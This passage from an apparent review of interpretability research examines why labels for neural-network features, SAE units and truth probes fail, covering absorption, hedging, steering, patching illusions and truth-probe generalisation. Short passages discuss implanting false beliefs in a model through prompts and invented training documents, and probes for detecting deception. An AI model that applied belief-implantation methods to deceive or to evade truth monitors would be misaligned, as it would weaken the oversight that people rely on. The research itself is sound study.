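The data contain no neutral or negative science sentences. "Science" and "positive science" therefore apply to the same sentences, and a probe trained on these data can reduce its errors by counting positive sentiment as weak evidence of science. This may be why the probes' scores fell at the highest correlations. The result at 1.0 shows that a suitable tool can handle data in which one concept never appears without the other, though the other can appear alone. It does not show that any tool can separate two concepts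 that always occur together.

### Features with exceptions

An SAE can also produce misleading features even when the data contain every case a researcher could want. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one such problem to the sparsity penalty. It arises when one concept implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S.

Let u and v be the network's directions for "starts with S" and "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The network's activation is u + v for "short" and u for any other word that starts with S. An SAE with two units could give the first unit the direction u and the second v, so that both fire on "short". Or it could give the second unit the direction u + v, so that only the second fires on "short". Both versions reconstruct the activations exactly, so which one training favors depends on the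 penalty on total activation. The table uses the frequencies from a toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained.

| Input | Share of inputs | Total activation with separate units | Total activation with a merged unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other words that start with S | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The merged version has a lower loss, so training favours it. This is still true if every dictionary direction must have length 1. The second unit then has to fire at √2 (about 1.41) on "short", and the average is 0.27.

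Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the unit for the narrower concept absorbs part of the wider one. They found a clear case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One unit seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1-score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A second unit, labelled "short", fired instead. When they switched off this second unit, the model became much less likely to give the right first letter for "short". They then removed only the part of the unit's direction that matched a probe for "starts with S", and switching off the rest had no significant effect. The "short" unit therefore also carried information about the word's first letter.

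A researcher who looks at the strongest activations of the first unit would see only words that start with S and would have no reason to suspect an exception. "Starts with S but isn't 'short'" describes this unit better than the obvious label does, even though it sounds like one of the philosophers' contrived rivals. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. It can also occur when the narrower concept doesn't always imply the wider one. In a toy model where the narrower concept occurred without the wider one 5% of the time, the unit for the wider concept fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

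### Features that mix correlated concepts

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. Hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer units than the network has directions.

With the same two directions and frequencies, an SAE that has only one unit gets a lower average error by mixing the directions. If the unit's direction is u, it reconstructs every S-word except "short" perfectly. It misses v whenever "short" appears, which gives a squared error of 1 on that word and an average of 0.05 over all inputs. If the direction is instead 0.973u + 0.230v, the error on "short" drops to 0.55 and the error on the other S-words rises to 0.05, so the average is 0.038. No other direction gives a lower average. In a toy model with these frequencies, Chanin and colleagues found that the trained unit contained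 about a quarter as much of the second direction as of the first.

The mixture can easily mislead someone who labels features by their strongest activations. The unit mostly tracks the first letter, but it fires at 1.203 on "short" and at 0.973 on an ordinary S-word, so the passages that activate it most strongly will all contain "short".

Hedging requires only that two properties be correlated. If they tend to exclude each other, the single unit learns a negative component of the second property, so it fires less when that property is present. When the properties were only correlated, an SAE with one unit per direction recovered both correctly. This is hard to arrange for a language model because nobody knows how many directions it has, and even very wide SAEs seem to miss some.

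Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real models by adding 64 units to an existing SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy with no added units. If the old units had contained traces of what the new ones tracked, they should have lost those traces during this training. The old units did lose them, by more than random directions would explain. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new unit responded to web-page code that loads style sheets, and the old unit that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in such code to link to style sheets and other files.

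The number of units therefore affects which concept fits a feature, even though the network stays the same. In a wide SAE, the best label may need exceptions, and in a narrow one it may need to include parts of correlated concepts. The matryoshka SAE, a newer design, makes the first units reconstruct the activations without the rest, which reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved several scores by giving those first units less weight. They don't expect a single weight to remove both problems, because the right balance differs from one pair of concepts to another.

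### What steering can show

All of these results compare a feature's activation with the input. Steering tests whether the network uses the feature. If a researcher increases the activation of the stop-sign unit on a photograph of an empty road and the classifier then outputs "stop sign", the later layers evidently use the unit's activation to produce that label.

It is less clear that steering supports the label "stop sign" over "red octagon". If red octagons and stop signs coincided in training, the later layers would have learned to report a stop sign whenever a red-octagon unit fired, so we would expect the same result under either label. Steering can favour one label only if the two imply different outputs from the network. For example, a network that writes captions might describe a table as red and octagonal if the unit stood for that shape and colour, but mention a stop sign if it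 stood for stop signs. The researcher also has to check that steering leaves unrelated outputs unchanged, because a unit that makes every caption more alarming is not specifically about signs.

Mueller and colleagues made this second check. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation on the training data. Probes on the model's final layer then showed how far the evidence for every concept value had moved. The selectivity of the feature for concept value i is

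selectivity = |change in i| / Σ |change in j|

where the sum runs over all values j of the other concepts. For a sentiment feature, it covers eight values: two of voice, two of tense and four of domain. The table gives the average selectivity for three kinds of autoencoder at two levels of correlation between science and positive sentiment.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
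|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Steering pushed the intended concept in the right direction, but every average selectivity was below 1, so the unrelated changes typically added up to more than the intended one. If a sentiment feature has a selectivity of 0.29, the average unrelated value moves 43% as far as the target. A few individual features were much more selective, and the best reached 1.29 in Pythia. Raising the correlation in the training data had no consistent effect.

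Mueller and colleagues had expected steering to be highly selective, since most features seemed to respond to a single concept. But steering an SAE unit that responds to one concept can still affect others, because the encoder determines when the unit fires, while the decoder determines what steering it adds to the network's activations. For example, a unit can fire only on positive sentences and still have a decoder direction that overlaps with the directions later layers use for "science" or "past tense".

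Some of the side effects may also come from the strength of the intervention, because steering a feature at five times its normal maximum pushes the network into states it would probably never reach by itself. Mueller and colleagues also used weaker settings, but to test whether the effects of two features add up. The sum of the features' separate effects explained between 98% and 100% of the variation when both were steered together. So the features hardly interacted, even though each one affected several concepts. For the shift autoencoders, this additivity follows from the set-up, because both the steering and the linear probe act on the final layer. The result is more informative for the SAEs in the middle of the network.

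Examples of steered text suggest how a correlation between concepts in the training data can affect a feature's label. The researchers gave Pythia the opening "It has been found that" and turned up an SAE's feature for positive sentiment. When the SAE had been trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, the model repeated a phrase about the most important part of the process. When the correlation was 1.0, it wrote about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system. "Positive and technical" might describe the second SAE's feature better than "positive", though one continuation is weak evidence.

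### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Researchers can copy a feature's activation from one input to another instead of turning the feature up, a method called activation patching. In subspace patching, they copy only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. This can have the expected effect even when the network does not use that direction.

The street-sign classifier could have two neurons like these. The first has an activation of 1 on photographs with a stop sign and 0 on the rest, but no later layer uses it. The second has an activation of 0 on every photograph, though increasing it would make later layers classify the photograph as containing a stop sign. The network detects signs elsewhere. The pair of activations is (1, 0) with a stop sign and (0, 0) without one.

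The direction (1, 1)/√2 gives the two neurons equal weight. The activation along it is 1/√2 with a stop sign and 0 without. Copying this value into a photograph without a sign changes the pair from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The increase in the second neuron moves the network towards reporting a stop sign, so the direction seems to carry the concept. But copying both neurons' activations gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output.

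Makelov and colleagues described such cases in 2023 as an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would find acceptable can also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. In the example, comparing the patch with a copy of both neurons reveals the problem. But the second neuron may seem unused only because of the photographs sampled. If it becomes active at night and every photograph in the sample shows daylight, the direction may belong to a mechanism that the researcher hasn't yet observed.

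The same concern applies to causal abstraction, a more general way of testing explanations. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The explanation passes if changing the activations has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variables. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly for a task they could not perform.

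Part of the reason is that different inputs usually produce different activations. A complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations and assign whatever value the algorithm needs, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs. Most studies allow only linear maps, which are much less flexible, but this assumes that the network encodes its concepts linearly. Even without arbitrary maps, Méloux and colleagues found many perfect matches in a tiny network. A successful intervention therefore supports a label only to the extent that the same method would have failed with a wrong label.

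### What a feature responds to and what it causes

Even a sound intervention may lead to a different label for a feature than its activations suggest. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the features that detect a concept in a model's input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their steering experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the output. These features changed the target concept much more but were slightly less selective.

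The absorbing unit in Gemma shows that one feature can have both kinds of label. It responds to the word "short", and one of its effects is to pass later layers the information that the word starts with S. Labelling the unit from the passages that activate it would reveal the first fact, and an experiment on spelling would reveal the second. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher couldn't predict either one from the other.

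Choosing a single label for a feature resembles choosing between Neander's and Millikan's accounts of the frog. For most practical purposes, reporting both labels is simpler. Detecting deception in a model's input requires a feature that responds to it, while preventing deceptive answers requires one that affects those answers.

### Contrasts designed in advance

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by constructing inputs in which the candidate properties vary separately. If the researcher changes only one property at a time, the result depends on the starting input. Suppose a unit fires only on shapes that are both red and octagonal. Starting from a blue triangle, changing either the colour or the shape has no effect, so the unit seems to respond to neither. Starting from a red octagon, changing either one switches the unit off. Testing all four combinations shows that the unit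 fires only when both properties are present, but the number of combinations grows quickly as properties are added.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, takes a different approach, which holds one contrast fixed and lets everything else vary at its natural rate. He applied it to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, and to 188 elements of the Python programming language. One of them is the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction. A neuron that is active on loops might be responding to the loop or just to the word "for", so Wilam generates three sets of code:

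- Set A contains "for" loops.
- Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, in a piece of quoted text or in a comprehension, which is a compact way to build a list.
- Set C is ordinary code, whether or not it contains the word.

Variable names, length, nesting and the surrounding instructions vary at the rates found in about 253,000 real Python files. Set C supplies each neuron's usual mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ at a given kind of position in the code, and these turn an activation x into

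z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. If a neuron averages 5 on loops and 2 on other uses of "for", and its usual spread is 1.5, its entry is (5 − 2) / 1.5 = 2. The subtraction cancels out the contribution of the word alone.

Sets A and B each contained 720 pieces of code, and Wilam generated them twice with different names and surroundings. The difference between the two resulting profiles gave him a unit of noise for measuring other differences. The two profiles were very similar, with a median cosine of 0.986. He also shuffled the labels of sets A and B to see how large a profile would arise by chance. For the 31 elements he could test this way, the real profile was at least seven times larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

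Wilam then compared the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for different elements. Those for "for" loops and those for comprehensions with "for" overlapped by about 26%. Two random sets would overlap by 5%, and repeating the measurement for loops gave an overlap of 87%, so these neurons do not simply respond to the word "for". The model receives "for" as one token at the start of a line and as another when it is indented. The neurons for these two kinds of loop overlapped by only 49%, so they do not simply respond to loops either.

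Wilam also tested how switching off the selected neurons affected the model's predictions for 16 elements, at points where Python's grammar determines what comes next. By the end of training, switching them off raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than switching off the same number of random neurons, an increase that cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third. The effect exceeded the random average for 14 of the 16 elements. Because he switched off 7,373 neurons at once, the test supports the set as a whole but provides little evidence about any one neuron.

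The profile also depends on the mixture of code, and it typically moved by 2.3 units of noise when Wilam changed the proportions of names, lengths and surroundings. For about half of the neurons, the "for"-loop reading depended on the length of the code. These results all come from one model and one programming language, and the method can test only concepts that someone has already named.

Set B should contain the same neighbouring instructions as set A. The most serious problem is that it did not for eight elements, including the "for" loop. For each of these, the largest gap in how often an instruction appeared was between 19 and 68 percentage points, above the planned limit of 15. Correcting for this moved the profile for "for" by about three units of noise and the profile for "with", another Python keyword, by 5.5. A similar test of the stop-sign unit would compare photographs of stop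 signs with photographs of other red octagons. If the stop signs stood beside roads and the other octagons were mostly indoors, the difference between the two sets would reflect roads as well as signs.

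## Labels that failed on trained language models

Mueller and colleagues could measure how badly a feature fitted "science" because they had generated the sentences and knew which ones were about science. Researchers have no such reference for checking the features of a model trained on ordinary text, so they mostly discover that a label is wrong when they run the model on text unlike the text they used to choose it.

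### One neuron and four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through the language model BERT and looked at neurons in its last layer. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a collection of novels.

In the same model, neuron 221 activated most strongly on different kinds of sentences in different datasets. On the Quora questions, the strongest activations came from questions about what a song meant, with the title in quotation marks, so "song titles" would have been a natural label. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they came from sentences that began with a date, such as 15 September 1940, and reported an event. In the novels, they came from sentences in which a character takes something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

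Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read sets of ten top-activating sentences and noted anything the sentences shared. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The annotators found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, just as often as for neurons. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences in BERT is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special. In Bau and colleagues' image network, random mixtures of units did much worse than individual units.

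Part of the explanation is that the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. Similar sentences also lie close together in this space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common, and what they have in common can differ from one collection to another.

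Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this by comparing the distances between the top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of distances match perfectly, directions with a pattern averaged 0.026 and directions without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so closeness may explain only part of the effect. The annotators may explain some of the rest, since one reported about 0.5 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

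They suggest that some directions track a concept only within one collection, while others track it everywhere, but they offer no better label for neuron 221. To look for both kinds of direction, they sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in every collection, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. BERT therefore does seem to have some directions with a consistent meaning, even though the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

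Neuron 221 might also respond to a single pattern that people have no name for. Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata's 2026 argument that neurons which seem to respond to several unrelated things often detect one coherent pattern. But random directions also looked meaningful, which makes this harder to believe of neuron 221.

Drawing the examples from more varied text reduces the risk. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), each neuron's top passages came from at least two of the collections that make up the Pile. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly on only one kind of text.

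### Labels that were too broad

In two cases from 2026, researchers replaced a failed label with a better one. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe SAE features directly from their vectors. The model first learned to imitate labels from Neuronpedia. It then wrote six candidate labels for each of thousands of further features, and a second model wrote four texts to fit each candidate. Each candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on those four texts, and further training made the first model more likely to write labels like the high-scoring ones.

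GPT-5 had labelled one of the features, in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, for Neuronpedia as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence written to fit this label, about an analyst who checks some figures, signs a report and sends it off, contains three such verbs but did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label was film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing invented titles such as *The Dog Hates Mondays* produced an activation of 12.44, while the highest value in Neuronpedia's records was 2.97. "Hates" is itself a third-person verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5's label probably described a wider concept that also fitted the passages it was given.

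The other feature is in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Neuronpedia's default label was about coding syntax, web development and programming instructions, but a sentence about adding a button to a web page produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer linked the feature to the programming language Dart and several of its libraries and commands. A sentence that mentioned these produced an activation of 135.54, above the recorded maximum of 80.59.

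He and colleagues also show how some labels changed during the explainer's training. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B was first labeled "HTML tags and their attributes" (HTML is the code that structures web pages). None of the ten sentences written from this label activated the feature strongly. The next label, about a tag for footnotes to tables, did no better. The final label was the tags for superscript text, and all ten sentences written from it activated the feature strongly.

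These examples do not show how often labels fail, because He and colleagues chose them to illustrate their method. Their averages over 300 held-out features in each of six layers are more informative. The table gives the generative accuracy, the measure that Han and colleagues used for SAGE, with half of the feature's recorded maximum as the threshold. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

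| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | Neuronpedia with Claude | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 27.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 27.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 16.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

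In the layer that contains the "Hates" feature, SAEExplainer's advantage over GPT-5 is only about four percentage points. In a separate significance test in the paper, GPT-5 scores slightly lower on the same layer, which makes the gap 5.9 points. Either way, the contrast between zero and 12.44 is far from typical. SAEExplainer's own labels also fail often, with between 42% and 73% of the sentences written from them missing the threshold.

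These figures don't measure the percentage of wrong labels, because a correct label can score badly if the model writes poor sentences from it, and the measure favours narrow labels. SAEExplainer may be especially prone to producing narrow labels because its training rewards the highest activation that a label can produce. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the labels predicted the effects of steering the feature less accurately. They conclude that optimising for the strongest activation loses some of a feature's broader meaning.

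In that steering test, a judge picks which of three sets of steered text matches the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, the judge was right for 38% of SAEExplainer's labels and 40% of GPT-5's. Labels for that layer therefore contained little usable information about the features' effects, however well they described the inputs.

Some independent evidence suggests that many of Neuronpedia's default labels are too broad. He and colleagues took the pairs of features in layer 15 of Llama whose vectors differed most, and measured what share of them had labels among the most similar 10% of all pairs. If the labels were unrelated to the vectors, the share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. In one pair, the default labels were "technical terms related to web development and design"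 and "technical terms related to databases and software development", while SAEExplainer's labels distinguished page styling from code that fills and updates databases.

### What a truth probe tracks

Researchers have tested the label "true" more thoroughly than most. They train linear probes on a language model's activations for true and false statements. A direction that separates the two may track truth, or it may track whether the statement is likely text, whether people commonly assert it, or whether it is both true and free of the word "not". On a list of simple facts about cities, all of these properties could divide the statements in nearly the same way.

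In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, as recounted in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026).

Poulis and colleagues looked for the cause by training a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training statements all had the form "The city of Paris is in France", and some named the wrong country. By layer 4, the probe was nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. The researchers then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured the AUROC, which is 1 if every true statement scores higher than every false one, about 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if every false statement scores higher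 than every true one. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0.

This result is worse than failure, and it helps to identify what the probe was tracking. A direction for "true and not negated" would treat all negated statements alike, so its AUROC on them would be about 0.5. To get 0, the direction must respond more to false negated statements than to true ones. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The product

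m = t · p

is +1 exactly when the city is in the country named. On plain statements m equals t, so "the city and country match" and "true" are coextensive. On negated statements m equals −t, which reverses every answer. "The city and country match" is therefore a better label for the probes in these early layers.

The probes in the middle layers classified negated statements correctly. To trace the change, Poulis and colleagues measured the shares of the truth-related variation in the activations that lay along two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1. At layer 12, both were about 0.33, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 and concluded that the model needs two directions to represent truth. Poulis and colleagues think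 the earlier study observed the model partway through a computation.

Other tests support the label "true" over some rival labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, who trained probes on plain and negated statements about cities and tested them on negated statements about the English meanings of Spanish words. The probes were right 96% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 99% in Llama-2-70B. A classifier trained on the wording of the same statements, without the model's activations, was right 50% of the time, so the probes had learned more than which words and phrases appear in true statements.

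This is also evidence against a simple form of the "likely text" label. A familiar pairing of words makes a negated statement false, as in "The Spanish word 'perro' does not mean 'dog'", so a direction that responded to familiar pairings would classify negated statements backwards. But a language model's estimate of how likely a text is can take "not" into account, so a version of the label based on that estimate might still be correct.

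The same re-examination includes a much poorer result. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one number is smaller than another. Accuracy was 7% in the 13-billion-weight model and 55% in the 70-billion-weight model. A probe that detected "the first number is larger" would be right on all the training statements and wrong on all the test statements, so that label fits the smaller model's probe better than "true" does. Neither label fits the larger model's probe well, since it did little better than guessing.

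Truth probes also work less well on statements that a model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues used sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and statements about how many cities on a list are in a given country. The probes could separate true from false in these statements only in much later layers than they could for simple facts, and probes trained on simple facts became less reliable as the number of steps grew. However, the claim that exactly two of two listed cities are in France behaved like a simple fact. The model can check this claim by looking up each city, without counting. A probe trained on simple facts may therefore track "matches a stored fact", a narrower concept than "true".

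*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a similar dependence on knowledge in small language models. A probe that can use all the activations at a layer separates true from false statements better than a single fixed axis, and the gap widens with the share of facts the model cannot produce itself.

Poulis and colleagues describe mixed results for wider changes of topic. In 2025, Bao and colleagues found that truth probes carried over well to simple logical combinations of the training statements, but less well to questions from large general-knowledge tests. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one task did not carry over to others, but that training on more than 40 data sets helped, presumably because the variety ruled out some rival concepts.

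Even a probe that passes all of these tests might track what the model treats as true rather than what is true. Researchers can distinguish the two by making a model accept a falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports doing this in two ways, by stating the false claim in the prompt and by training the model further on invented documents written as if it were true. After either treatment, standard truth probes tended to classify the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

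The label "commonly asserted" could explain the effect of the documents, since the claim appeared in them many times. It explains the effect of the prompt less well, because a single prompt does not make a claim common. The label "treated as true by the model in this context" fits both effects. However, a different set of probes, which the researchers trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, could distinguish all but the most plausible ones from real facts. The model's activations therefore still contained information about the difference, even though the standard probes did not detect it.

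A probe labelled "true" might also be detecting "not false". If every training statement is either true or false, the two concepts apply to exactly the same statements. They differ on statements that are neither, such as one about a city that someone has just invented. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with only two answers cannot account for such statements. It still gives them a probability of being true.

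Some researchers start by assuming that the model represents the concept they want to find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) introduces its method by supposing "prior knowledge" that the model internally represents a yes-or-no feature, which leaves only the task of finding the feature's direction.

Training could plausibly produce a direction for truth, even though language models learn only to predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of later text.

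This history supports the label "true" in one respect, because the direction developed by distinguishing true statements from false ones. But the direction helped the network only because one false statement made others more likely. A theory like Millikan's could therefore assign it the content "more true statements will follow" or "this text comes from an accurate source". These concepts coincide with truth in the training data, but would differ from it for a true statement in a document full of errors.

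### Interpretable features in random networks

A label can also fit a feature's activations without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights to find out how often this might happen.

The experiment compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. Another did the same but kept the trained word embeddings. A third used the weights from before training began. The control kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same embedding twice. A language model then wrote labels for 100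 features sampled from each SAE and checked them by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Chen found that rules that ignore the label can do well at fuzzing, but if such shortcuts had produced the high scores here, the control should have scored well too.

Comparisons of trained and random models gave varying results. In the smallest Pythia model, features from the random versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained version. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from chess games when the transformer had been trained. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many meaningful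 concepts in language appear rarely, and SAEs are designed to find features that are rarely active.

A random network can yield interpretable features because it still treats each word consistently. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and the few nonzero entries of z mark which directions are present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that the nonlinear steps of a random network make activations look sparser. They did not determine which of these effects matters more in full-sized models.

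They expected the random networks to yield simpler features, and measured this by how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of its total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature fires on only one token and 3 if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that most of their features responded to one or a few particular tokens.

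A label such as "the word 'ship'" may be accurate for a feature of this kind. An explainer could easily write "ships" instead, which would be too broad, because passages that contain the word are nearly always about ships. If the embeddings are random too, nothing in the network connects "ship" with "vessel", so a label that covers both must be wrong. In a trained model, the feature may respond to the word or to the subject, and a researcher can check which by testing it on passages about vessels that never use the word "ship".

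The result also matters for theories that base content on history. A network with random weights has no training history, so training cannot have selected any of its directions for responding to a concept. If labels for its features score as well as those for a trained network's features, we cannot infer from a good score that training gave a feature its function.

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs learned more complex features from trained models than from random ones, particularly in later layers, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference. They recommend routinely running the same tests on a randomised version of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is also about this comparison.

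### Rivals to a corrected label

A label that replaces a failed one has passed only the tests that someone thought to run. In the sentence that produced an activation of 12.44, the word "Hates" is capitalised and appears in a joking list of film titles, so the activation also supports the labels "the capitalised word 'Hates'", "titles about dislike" and "lists of invented films". The published example doesn't include "hates" in an ordinary sentence or a film called *The Dog Loves Mondays*. Testing either one would rule out some of these labels.

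The Dart label has the same weakness. The test sentence mentions Dart's core library, a file from a toolkit for building apps, a class called Zone and two terms for delayed operations. Any one of these might have activated the feature by itself.

Low activations can be more informative. Those on the three verbs in the sentence about the analyst are good evidence against the label "third-person singular verbs", which implies that all three should activate the feature. But a zero activation rules out only labels that imply an activation there, so all the narrower labels remain possible.

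Labels for abstract concepts are harder to correct because many other properties accompany the concept. In Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features, a feature labeled "deception" might instead respond to long sentences, or to formal language combined with negation. Checking the label against the passages that most activate the feature is circular, since those passages suggested the label. Sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases would be better tests, because they resemble deception without being deceptive.

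There is no record of the correct labels for a trained language model's features, so researchers can only compare a proposed label with the feature's activations on text they choose. This means nobody can calculate what proportion of existing labels are wrong. Researchers found the known failures by testing labels on different text, and they usually found a more accurate description as well. A label with no known failures may be correct, or nobody may have tested it on text that would reveal the error.
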